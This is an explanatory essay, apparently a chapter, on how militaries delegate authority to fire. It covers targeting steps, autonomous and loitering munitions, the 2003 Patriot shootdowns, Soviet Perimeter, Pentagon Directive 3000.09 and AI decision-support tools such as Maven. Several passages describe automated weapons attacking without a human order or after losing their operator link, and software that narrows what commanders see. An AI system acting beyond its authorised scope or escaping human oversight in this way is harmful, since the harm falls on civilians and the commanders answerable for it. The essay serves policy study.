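| Free | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Tight | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 15 |

This is the always/never problem again, except that a commander can change the balance from hour to hour. He might order "free" when he knows none of his own aircraft are flying and "hold" when a formation is due home. "Tight" protects friendly aircraft unless the crew mistakes one for hostile, in which case the crew can shoot it down without exceeding its permission.

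Engagement authority is the power of a named commander or operator to approve an attack on a given target. The rules of engagement might allow attacks on bridges, for example, but reserve the decision on each bridge for a general. Commanders often reserve decisions this way when they expect more civilian deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to kill more than about thirty civilians. The general who ran the air war said afterwards that they had proposed more than fifty such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing others.

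### One air strike, step by step

Take the president who lets her general destroy any ammunition depot in the border district for ten days, and suppose that her forces follow the American targeting method, which has six steps. (The Pentagon revised its guidance in 2026 with a larger role for AI in mind.)

The general first sets an objective, such as halving the enemy's artillery fire within a week. The president can still withdraw her permission or exclude part of the district, and the general can decide that other targets matter more.

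Analysts then look for depots and gather evidence about each one. An analyst can end the strike by noticing that the trucks outside the building are carrying flour. The staff also check the location against the no-strike list of places that the law of war protects, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. If the building is on that list, the strike stops unless a senior commander finds, on new evidence, that it has lost its protection. A separate list covers lawful targets that commanders have restricted, such as a power station that they may attack only in a way that allows quick repair.

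In the third step, planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They work out how far the blast and fragments would reach, which buildings stand within that distance and how many people are likely to be inside. If a canteen nearby holds forty people at noon and two at three in the morning, they will probably propose a night attack. They may also choose a smaller bomb, or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. The American method, as the Joint Chiefs set it out in 2012, does not predict secondary explosions, which may be the greatest danger when the target is an ammunition depot. If no available weapon keeps the expected harm within the commander's limit, the planners have to drop the target or send it to someone more senior.

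The officer with engagement authority then decides, with advice from a lawyer. The Cove proposes questions for a legal officer to ask about targets that software has recommended, most of which would suit any target. They include whether the force can tell from its own evidence that the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and whether the force's own rules of engagement permit the strike. The last question on the list is what the officer would ask if he had ten more seconds. The lawyer has no veto, but a commander who overrules him will have trouble justifying the strike later if it goes wrong.

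In the fifth step, the air staff assign an aircraft, the crew plan the flight and the pilot carries out the attack. The operations centre can recall him as long as the radio works. He can also break off the attack himself if he sees buses inside the fence or can't find the right building. If he drops a laser-guided bomb, he may be able to steer it into an empty field in the last seconds before impact. He usually can't redirect a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates once he has dropped it.

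Finally, analysts assess the damage. They are too late to stop this strike, but if they find that the building held flour, the general can suspend the other strikes until he knows why it was targeted.

When a target moves or appears unexpectedly, forces use a shorter cycle, which an article in The Cove lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The checks remain, but each person has much less time for them. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has thirty seconds to give his advice.

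In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off early to answer an emergency and had not received the list, and some of the aircraft's communications then failed. The crew relied on a description of a different building. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to headquarters staff, who had the list but did not notice the match. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list instantly, so a person is not always the best safeguard.

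The people who can stop a strike offer less protection if they all depend on the same information, as launch crews do when they all receive the same forged message. If five people review the depot strike and each has an independent 30 percent chance of spotting a given error, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). If all five look at the same mislabelled photograph, they will tend to miss the same error, and that chance could fall towards 30 percent.

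### Refusal and punishment

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which anyone of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley told his court martial that he had followed his captain's orders. The court convicted him of murdering at least 22 people, and the appeal judges held that such an order would have been no defence. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from the air, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. No regulation could have set out in advance what he should do, so he had to recognise what was happening and be willing to oppose men on his own side.

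Few cases are so clear. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can be court-martialled for disobedience, so refusing is a serious personal risk unless the order is obviously illegal. The pilot over the depot sees a roof and a fence, and has to trust the analysts about what lies beneath. Officers can say no, as The Cove reminds them at the end of its article, but an officer with ninety seconds and little information will often lack good grounds for refusing.

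Commanders also answer for what their subordinates do. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a commander must prevent and repress violations by the forces he controls. He is responsible if he knew about a crime, or should have known from the information he had, and did not take the steps open to him. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar principle. Military discipline goes further than criminal law. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain whose crew negligently causes a collision with another ship while she is asleep. The navy still removes her from command, because it expects a captain to build a crew that can act responsibly without her.

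Filler applies the same reasoning to AI. In his view, a commander who lets a machine carry out an attack within set limits has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. If people can't react quickly enough during the attack, they must exercise judgement earlier, when they write the rules of engagement and decide what the system may do. He concedes that commanders can properly use only systems whose behaviour they can foresee reasonably well. Much of his argument depends on this condition. A court can fairly punish a commander who sent out a system he knew to be erratic, but it has much less reason to punish one who tested a system carefully and met a failure nobody expected.

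Punishment is uneven even for people. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined sixteen of its members with reprimands and other administrative measures. It brought no criminal charges because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The threat of punishment probably still makes crews and commanders more careful, but it cannot have that effect on software, which has no rank or liberty to lose.

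Some advocates of autonomous weapons reply that a machine does not need the threat, since it feels no anger or fear and could refuse forbidden attacks more consistently than an exhausted soldier. This argument has merit for simple rules, such as never firing at coordinates on a list, but is weaker for judgements about hostile intent or proportionate harm. Filler describes a system that has learned in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile and is then used in the countryside, where civilians ordinarily behave that way. The system would pick out the wrong people even while working as its designers intended.

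### The release consent signal

A modern bomb under an aircraft's wing receives its target coordinates and most of its commands over a digital data link. The American standard for this connection, MIL-STD-1760, also provides a signal called release consent, which travels on its own wire. *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (LTV Missiles and Electronics Group, 1987) lists it separately from the digital data, among the discrete signals, which are either on or off. The weapon is supposed to accept a dangerous command, such as an instruction to arm its warhead, only while release consent is on.

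In a typical attack, the crew switches on power to the weapon when it expects to fight. The weapon tests itself and reports its condition, and the aircraft's weapons computer sends it the coordinates. Just before release, the aircraft puts voltage on the release consent wire and sends the arming command over the data link. The computer checks that every condition for release holds and then signals the rack to open its hooks. If a software fault sends a stray arming command an hour earlier, the weapon should ignore it because the consent wire is off. Voltage put on the wire by a fault also does nothing by itself, because the weapon hasn't received an arming command.

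Engineers apply the same idea to bomb racks and rocket motor ignition systems. *MIL-STD-2088B*, the standard for bomb racks, requires a safety lock that can return to its safe position when "the intent to release the store is no longer present" or the power fails. (A store is anything an aircraft carries under its wings, including a bomb.) *MIL-STD-1901A*, the standard for ignition systems, requires designers to prevent arming until there has been a valid launch or a confirmation that somebody intends one. It also forbids designs in which one failure could defeat this protection.

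In these standards, intent amounts to an electrical signal, and the circuit cannot check whose intent it represents. In a crewed fighter, the signal normally follows from switches that the pilot sets. In an uncrewed aircraft, it could follow from a distant operator's command or from a program on board. A permissive action link needs a code that the crew does not have, whereas release consent comes from the aircraft itself. Release consent therefore does little to stop a person or program that already controls the aircraft, though it protects well against faults and accidents.

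### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. The United States has eleven combatant commands, the newest of which, Space Command, dates from 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

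ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) describes AutoWarCom as a functional combatant command, one that has a task instead of a region. Its commander would be directly below the defense secretary in the chain of command but would not automatically control every drone. Under section 162, forces operating in a region normally come under that region's commander unless the secretary directs otherwise. In 2026, the office now preparing the new command sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command, which covers the Middle East. On the usual reading of the law, Central Command's chain decides when to use them.

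The plan would also blur the line between the services, which equip forces, and the commands, which use them. Hegseth said that he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations". This could help the people who build drones learn from the people who fight with them. It could also weaken control, because officers who had bought a system and promised results from it might be slower to report that it was unsafe. A Senate proposal for a similar robotics command would also give it authority over operational testing, according to an article in the National Law Review. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up a component of the Autonomous Warfare Command.

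At the start of December 2026, the Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist, but a team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, was preparing it. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's 30 November memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry, so the command seems closer to a supplier than to a headquarters that orders strikes.

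Sources disagree on whether Congress has to approve a new combatant command. Vincent writes that it must be authorised in law. The National Law Review article says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and cites Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. Both could be partly right, since the article expects that the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

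Money is a more immediate obstacle. The start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate without the other party's votes. In October, Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the bill's passage was in doubt. By late November it had no way forward, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Senate's robotics proposal was still in negotiation on 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). It will expire with the rest of the defence bill if Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. If no legislation comes, according to the Project Agincourt memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

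## Weapons permitted to fire without a human decision each time

A soldier whose rules of engagement let him attack enemy troops on sight still has to decide whether each person he sees is one of them. Once a commander has activated an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision. The weapon attacks whatever matches the description in its software, whether that happens once or many times, and each attack is authorised as long as it stays within a valid permission. Landmines have worked in roughly this way for more than a century. Their permission to fire has no time limit, so a mine may kill a farmer forty years after a soldier buries it.

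### One activation, many attacks

Suppose a commander expects enemy tanks to come through a valley in the evening. She launches six loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it and explode. She permits them to attack armoured vehicles inside a rectangle of four kilometres by ten, between six and eight o'clock, and turns to other work. That one decision can lead to up to six attacks.

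Farmers and delivery drivers also use the valley. If thirty civilian vehicles pass through each hour, and the software mistakes one in fifty of them for an armoured vehicle, she should expect about 1.2 mistakes in two hours. A second road with the same traffic would double that number. At two in the morning, with only three civilian vehicles an hour, she should expect about 0.12 mistakes over the same period. If the munitions could search for a whole day at evening traffic levels, the software would make about fourteen mistakes. At most six of those could end in an attack, even if the software is much less accurate than its makers told her, because she launched only six munitions.

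The time limit also helps prevent attacks based on outdated information. If a ceasefire begins at nine, or villagers start to flee through the valley on tractors, she will no longer want the attacks, and her permission will already have expired.

The weapon has to keep to most of these limits by itself, and some are easier to enforce than others. A timer is simple, and an enemy can hardly interfere with it. Keeping the weapon inside the rectangle is harder, because it depends on an accurate position and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. Telling an armoured vehicle from a tractor is hardest, because the software has to cope with mud, smoke, camouflage and vehicles that were not in its training data. A commander who distrusts the recognition software can partly compensate by setting a short time limit and using few weapons.

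Her munitions would probably count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but Just Security points out that the Pentagon's examples are all a particular formation of tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla. "Any armoured vehicle" seems too broad to count as a specific target group.

### How many attacks finish before someone can stop them

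A human on the loop could stop the munitions after a first mistake, but some further attacks may finish before the stop takes effect. Their number depends on a simple rule:

attacks completed before a stop = firing rate × total delay

The delay runs from the first wrong attack until the supervisor's stop command takes effect. Suppose she takes 7 seconds to notice the mistake and 5 to decide to stop the weapon, and the command takes 3 seconds to travel over the link and take effect, for a total of 15 seconds. A weapon that attacks once every 3 seconds would complete five attacks in that time, at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds.

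The same supervisor would stop a weapon that attacked once a minute before its second attack, but she would be too late to prevent fifteen attacks by one that attacked once a second. If it attacked every 3 seconds, she would have to notice the first mistake, decide to stop the weapon and get the command to it within 3 seconds to prevent a second, which nobody can do reliably. If she supervised ten such weapons and all of them made the same mistake, they would make fifty attacks in 15 seconds, and she would probably take longer to notice because she had more to watch.

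For this purpose, an attack is complete once nobody can call it off. If a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target and has no abort command, the attack is complete at launch. A supervisor who watches for explosions therefore has to add the flight time to her delay.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making the weapon pause after, say, every two attacks until the supervisor lets it continue. It can then complete at most two attacks before she responds, however long she takes. The pause would be sensible for the munitions over the valley, but a warship facing eight incoming missiles could be sunk while its weapon waited for permission to continue.

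Even a fast supervisor needs some reason to think that the weapon is wrong. Two accidents in the invasion of Iraq show how hard it can be to recognize a weapon's mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, software identifies the threats and the crew gives the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

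On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them. They had about one minute to decide and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams aboard the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.

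A person decided to fire on the Tornado, so there was a human in the loop. A minute is enough time to withhold a command, but the crew had almost nothing to judge by except the software's classification, and their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

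On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot operators had mistaken the Hornet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the first American policy on autonomous weapons, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado accident, the batteries kept their launchers on standby. An officer who saw an apparent missile on the screen ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

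If Scharre's account is right, an order to prepare led to an attack that nobody had ordered. The officer had the authority to ready the launchers, and someone had chosen the automatic mode for good reasons. These decisions were deadly only in combination, and nobody seems to have realized this in time.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, with apparent success each time, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, a rate that testers could easily miss before a war. The board recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped with the Hornet, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado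 already had control and lacked the information they needed.

### When a weapon loses its link

Remote supervision depends on a radio link, so designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when the link fails. A drone that flies home or circles until the signal returns suspends the attack. If it continues to a target that an operator has already approved, it still follows a person's decision, but nobody can cancel the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target. If it looks for a new target, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even if an operator controlled it at takeoff.

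Several of these behaviours exist in real weapons. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could lose contact and still keep chasing a target that the operator had selected. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones had software that could adjust their course and pick out targets if the signal failed. Ukrainian intelligence describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can work where jamming blocks all radio control. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

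A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Such reports are hard to check because an attack looks the same from the ground whether an operator or a program chose the target.

An army that expects jamming has a strong reason to build drones that continue their mission after losing the signal, since an enemy could turn back drones that fly home when jammed. But while the signal is lost, the army's commanders may be unable to call the drones off for a ceasefire.

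The 2012 first edition of Directive 3000.09 listed "communications degradation" as a cause of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, the directive also barred it from attacking any target that an authorised operator had not selected. That rule prevents the worst outcome but means some missions will fail. It does not help a commander who wants to cancel an attack already under way.

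### Perimeter and the pledges on nuclear launch

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and cut communications before anyone could order the nuclear forces to retaliate. The Soviet system meant to address this risk, called Perimeter, went on duty in 1985.

David Hoffman describes Perimeter in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. In a crisis, the leadership would give permission in advance by switching the system on. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for working links to the General Staff. If it found explosions but no working links, officers on duty in a deep bunker would gain the power to launch. They would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving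 missiles.

People who knew the Soviet system disagree about how automatic it was. In Hoffman's account, planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But at least one senior officer of the Soviet missile forces told American researchers in the early 1990s that sensors alone would set off the launch. Yarynich's version is more detailed and seems more likely, but it relies on a few insiders and on records that are still secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its current settings are unknown.

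The officers in the bunker would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. They would know only that the sensors had reported explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering, which is the same information the machine would have. But a person might still hesitate where a machine would not. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen.

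Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who sees an uncertain warning may launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If he can switch on a system that guarantees retaliation after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This is a good argument as long as the sensors work and the leader trusts them. But the system can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

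In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither pledge. The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. It is not legally binding and has no means of verification. Perimeter as Yarynich described it would arguably comply with the Lima statement, since officers make the final decision.

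### The case for wider delegation

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose twenty explosive drones will reach a base within 60 seconds and the crew needs 10 seconds to examine and approve each shot. The crew can shoot at six of them, and fourteen get through. A weapon that fires every 3 seconds without waiting for approval can engage all twenty. At that rate, a supervisor would be too late to prevent five mistaken shots, but the weapon would also save the people on the base. A government that insists on a human decision each time would in effect be accepting the deaths of its own soldiers in such an attack.

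Jamming increases the need for weapons that can fire without approval each time, because a drone that needs a human decision before it attacks may be useless almost everywhere on a heavily jammed front. Radio traffic can also reveal the operator's position. With one operator per drone and three shifts a day, an army needs three thousand operators to keep a thousand drones in the air around the clock, while an opponent whose drones attack without individual approval may need a few dozen supervisors.

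Supporters of wider delegation can also say that it may improve human judgement. An operator with 3 seconds to look at a blurred picture can hardly exercise judgement, whereas a commander who sets the limits the day before can consult a lawyer, study the traffic in the valley and choose an hour when the road is empty. They can add that the realistic alternative to an autonomous munition is often an artillery barrage on the same valley, which would hit tractors as well as tanks.

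Military competition is another argument for these weapons. According to Bloomberg News, the new American targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Some American defence leaders have argued this for years, and the Congressional Research Service has recorded their argument in its briefings for Congress. A country that keeps a person in every decision may lose a war to an enemy that does not, and its restraint would then not protect anyone.

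American counter-drone policy already reflects some of this reasoning. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials who reject a request for such a system must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of getting the information they need. The memo speeds up delivery of the equipment but does not change the rules for using it.

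Speed is an almost unanswerable argument for letting weapons fire without human approval when they defend a ship or a base against missiles and drones. The targets are usually uncrewed, the area is small, and the danger lasts minutes. The crew sits beside the weapon, so jamming does not cut them off from it. These advantages shrink when an army sends autonomous weapons to hunt far behind the front. More civilians are present, the weapons search for longer, and nobody may be able to recall them. The attacker can also usually choose when to strike, so speed is a weaker reason to fire without approval. Jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy there, but the risk is also greatest. The comparison with artillery is fair only if commanders would otherwise have fired artillery. Cheap autonomous munitions might instead lead them to attack valleys they would have left alone.

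### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public edition of Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. It does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Developers must test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off the attack or, if it still has a link to an operator, ask before continuing. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and must let a trained operator switch functions off. Designers must also protect the weapon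 against tampering and cyberattack.

Most autonomous weapons also need high-level approval. The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. Before the forces receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment restarts the process. These officials approve a type of weapon, and a commander decides much later where to activate it and for how long.

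The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, most importantly supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles seems to qualify, even in automatic mode. The exemption is reasonable because the case for speed in such defence is strong, but it means that senior officials need not review the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented accidents with automatic fire. The directive does not apply to mines or autonomous cyber weapons.

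The Pentagon can also waive senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to another article from Breaking Defense. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that catalogues AI laws and bills, lists a provision requiring the defence secretary to inform congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Forces could still use the weapon in combat for up to a month before Congress hears of it.

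The directive makes many people responsible. Commanders and operators must use a weapon with care and within the law. The heads of the military services are responsible for design, testing and training, and the Pentagon's test director judges whether major systems have passed their tests. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which Pentagon personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. But its policy section does not settle who is to blame if everyone took appropriate care and the weapon still attacked a school bus.

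Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. According to an analysis from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the new text might make autonomous weapons easier to build because it showed developers exactly how to get approval. That is probably true, but a workable process does show developers how to get approval, and a vague one might have tempted people to avoid the review altogether.

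In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo rather than from Directive 3000.09. But the directive also requires monitoring, to catch changes that call for new tests, and officials who don't know whether it will happen can hardly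 be relying on it.

### The overdue update and the new targeting doctrine

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new edition seems to have been publicly reported by early December, so any changes remain unknown. According to Vincent's report, the 30 November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command set dates for creating robotics careers and consulting Congress. Her report did not mention a revised directive.

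The Pentagon may still have met its deadline without saying so, since it did not announce its new targeting doctrine in April either. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest publicly available version dates from 2018.

An update seems likely to loosen the existing restraints, though its wording is harder to predict. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports an earlier order requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the Pentagon would reconsider those restraints.

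The targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News described also warns the forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. If they are to come from the updated directive, the forces still lack those guidelines, although they already have a vision of systems that start attacks.

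In its reply to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for critical decisions and said its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A Patriot in automatic mode does both. The statement can still be accurate if the official was not counting such systems as AI, and as Breaking Defense observed, most autonomy in weapons is not AI in the full sense. The statement would be more reassuring if a rule backed it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop. The policy section of the 2023 edition doesn't require one either, so the official was describing a practice that the Pentagon is free to change.

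### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty would be harder to change. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but on 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members agreed to continue working on the issue for two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

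Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and the physicist Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed just to talk for a fourteenth year, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

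The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restricting all others. The commander with six munitions over the valley could probably still use them under such a treaty, because she limited them to armoured vehicles, a small area and two hours, but she could not send them after "any armed man". A careful commander would set much the same limits anyway, but a treaty would stop her superiors from loosening them if the war went badly.

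Verification is the hardest problem for any such treaty. The same drone can be set to wait for an operator's approval or to attack without it, so an inspector who examines it in a warehouse may learn nothing about how its owner will use it. States would have to rely on records of attacks, which armies rarely share, or on what investigators find afterwards. A treaty could still influence what companies build and what officers are willing to order.

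Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments negotiated the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they were worried about a Russian attack.

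## Software that recommends targets to commanders

The Geneva talks and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 concern weapons that attack on their own. Software that only recommends targets falls outside both, because a person still approves each attack. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a serious gap in American policy, since such software narrows an officer's options before she starts to choose. She keeps her formal authority as long as the rules require her approval. But if she cannot notice a wrong recommendation, or has no time to check it, the software in practice determines what her force attacks.

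### From sensor data to an approved target

Suppose the general authorized to destroy ammunition depots in the border district gets a decision-support system to help find them. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted radio messages, and groups those that concern the same place. An image-recognition model then labels each building and attaches a confidence score, such as 0.9 for "ammunition depot". A score of 0.9 means the label is right nine times out of ten only if tests on similar buildings have shown this.

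Next, the software ranks the candidates. A simple system might multiply a target's military value by the confidence score. A large depot worth 10 points, with a confidence of 0.6, would score 6. A smaller depot worth 7 points, with a confidence of 0.9, would score 6.3 and come first. If the designers had squared the value to give it more weight, the large depot would have come first, with 60 points to about 44. The formula sets the general's priorities, although he may never have heard of it.

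For each target near the top, the software proposes an aircraft and a bomb and estimates the harm to civilians. As usual, an analyst then picks a target, a lawyer advises, and the officer with engagement authority approves or rejects the strike. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, new intelligence shows that a target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The software finds one, but its bomb has a larger blast, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the lawyer can then weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target. Used this way, the software gives them a clearer choice than they would otherwise have.

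The American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. It includes Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it has the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters because a lawyer who starts with a finished justification has to find any flaws in an argument that already looks complete.

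### What the officer never sees

An officer can reject any target on the list, but she can't choose one that the software ranked too low to show her. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may accidentally reward a system for proposing targets that are easy to confirm. The system might then rank a parked army lorry above a hidden headquarters. Nobody would notice this from the list, because every target on it could be genuine.

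False alarms are more dangerous to civilians than missed targets. Suppose the border district has 4,000 buildings, of which 20 are depots, and the software recognises 90 percent of the depots and mislabels 1 percent of the other buildings as depots. It will flag 18 real depots and about 40 other buildings, so more than two-thirds of its proposals will be wrong. An officer who has heard that the software is 99 percent accurate would probably not expect so many errors.

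The software may also be used in conditions that its developers did not prepare it for. ARI, an American advocacy group, notes that Maven's image recognition was at first trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East. When American forces used it to track refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. People noticed the problem in that case, but if the mismatch were subtler, an officer could see a high confidence score and have no reason to doubt it.

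A commander could check the software's recommendation by looking at the original images or telephoning an analyst who knows the area. If she reads only the software's summary, she is applying the law to a picture of the situation that she can't test, an objection raised in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Her approval then adds little as a check on the software, however conscientious she is.

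### Seconds per decision

The time available for each target follows from a simple rule:

time per review = (reviewers × working time) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

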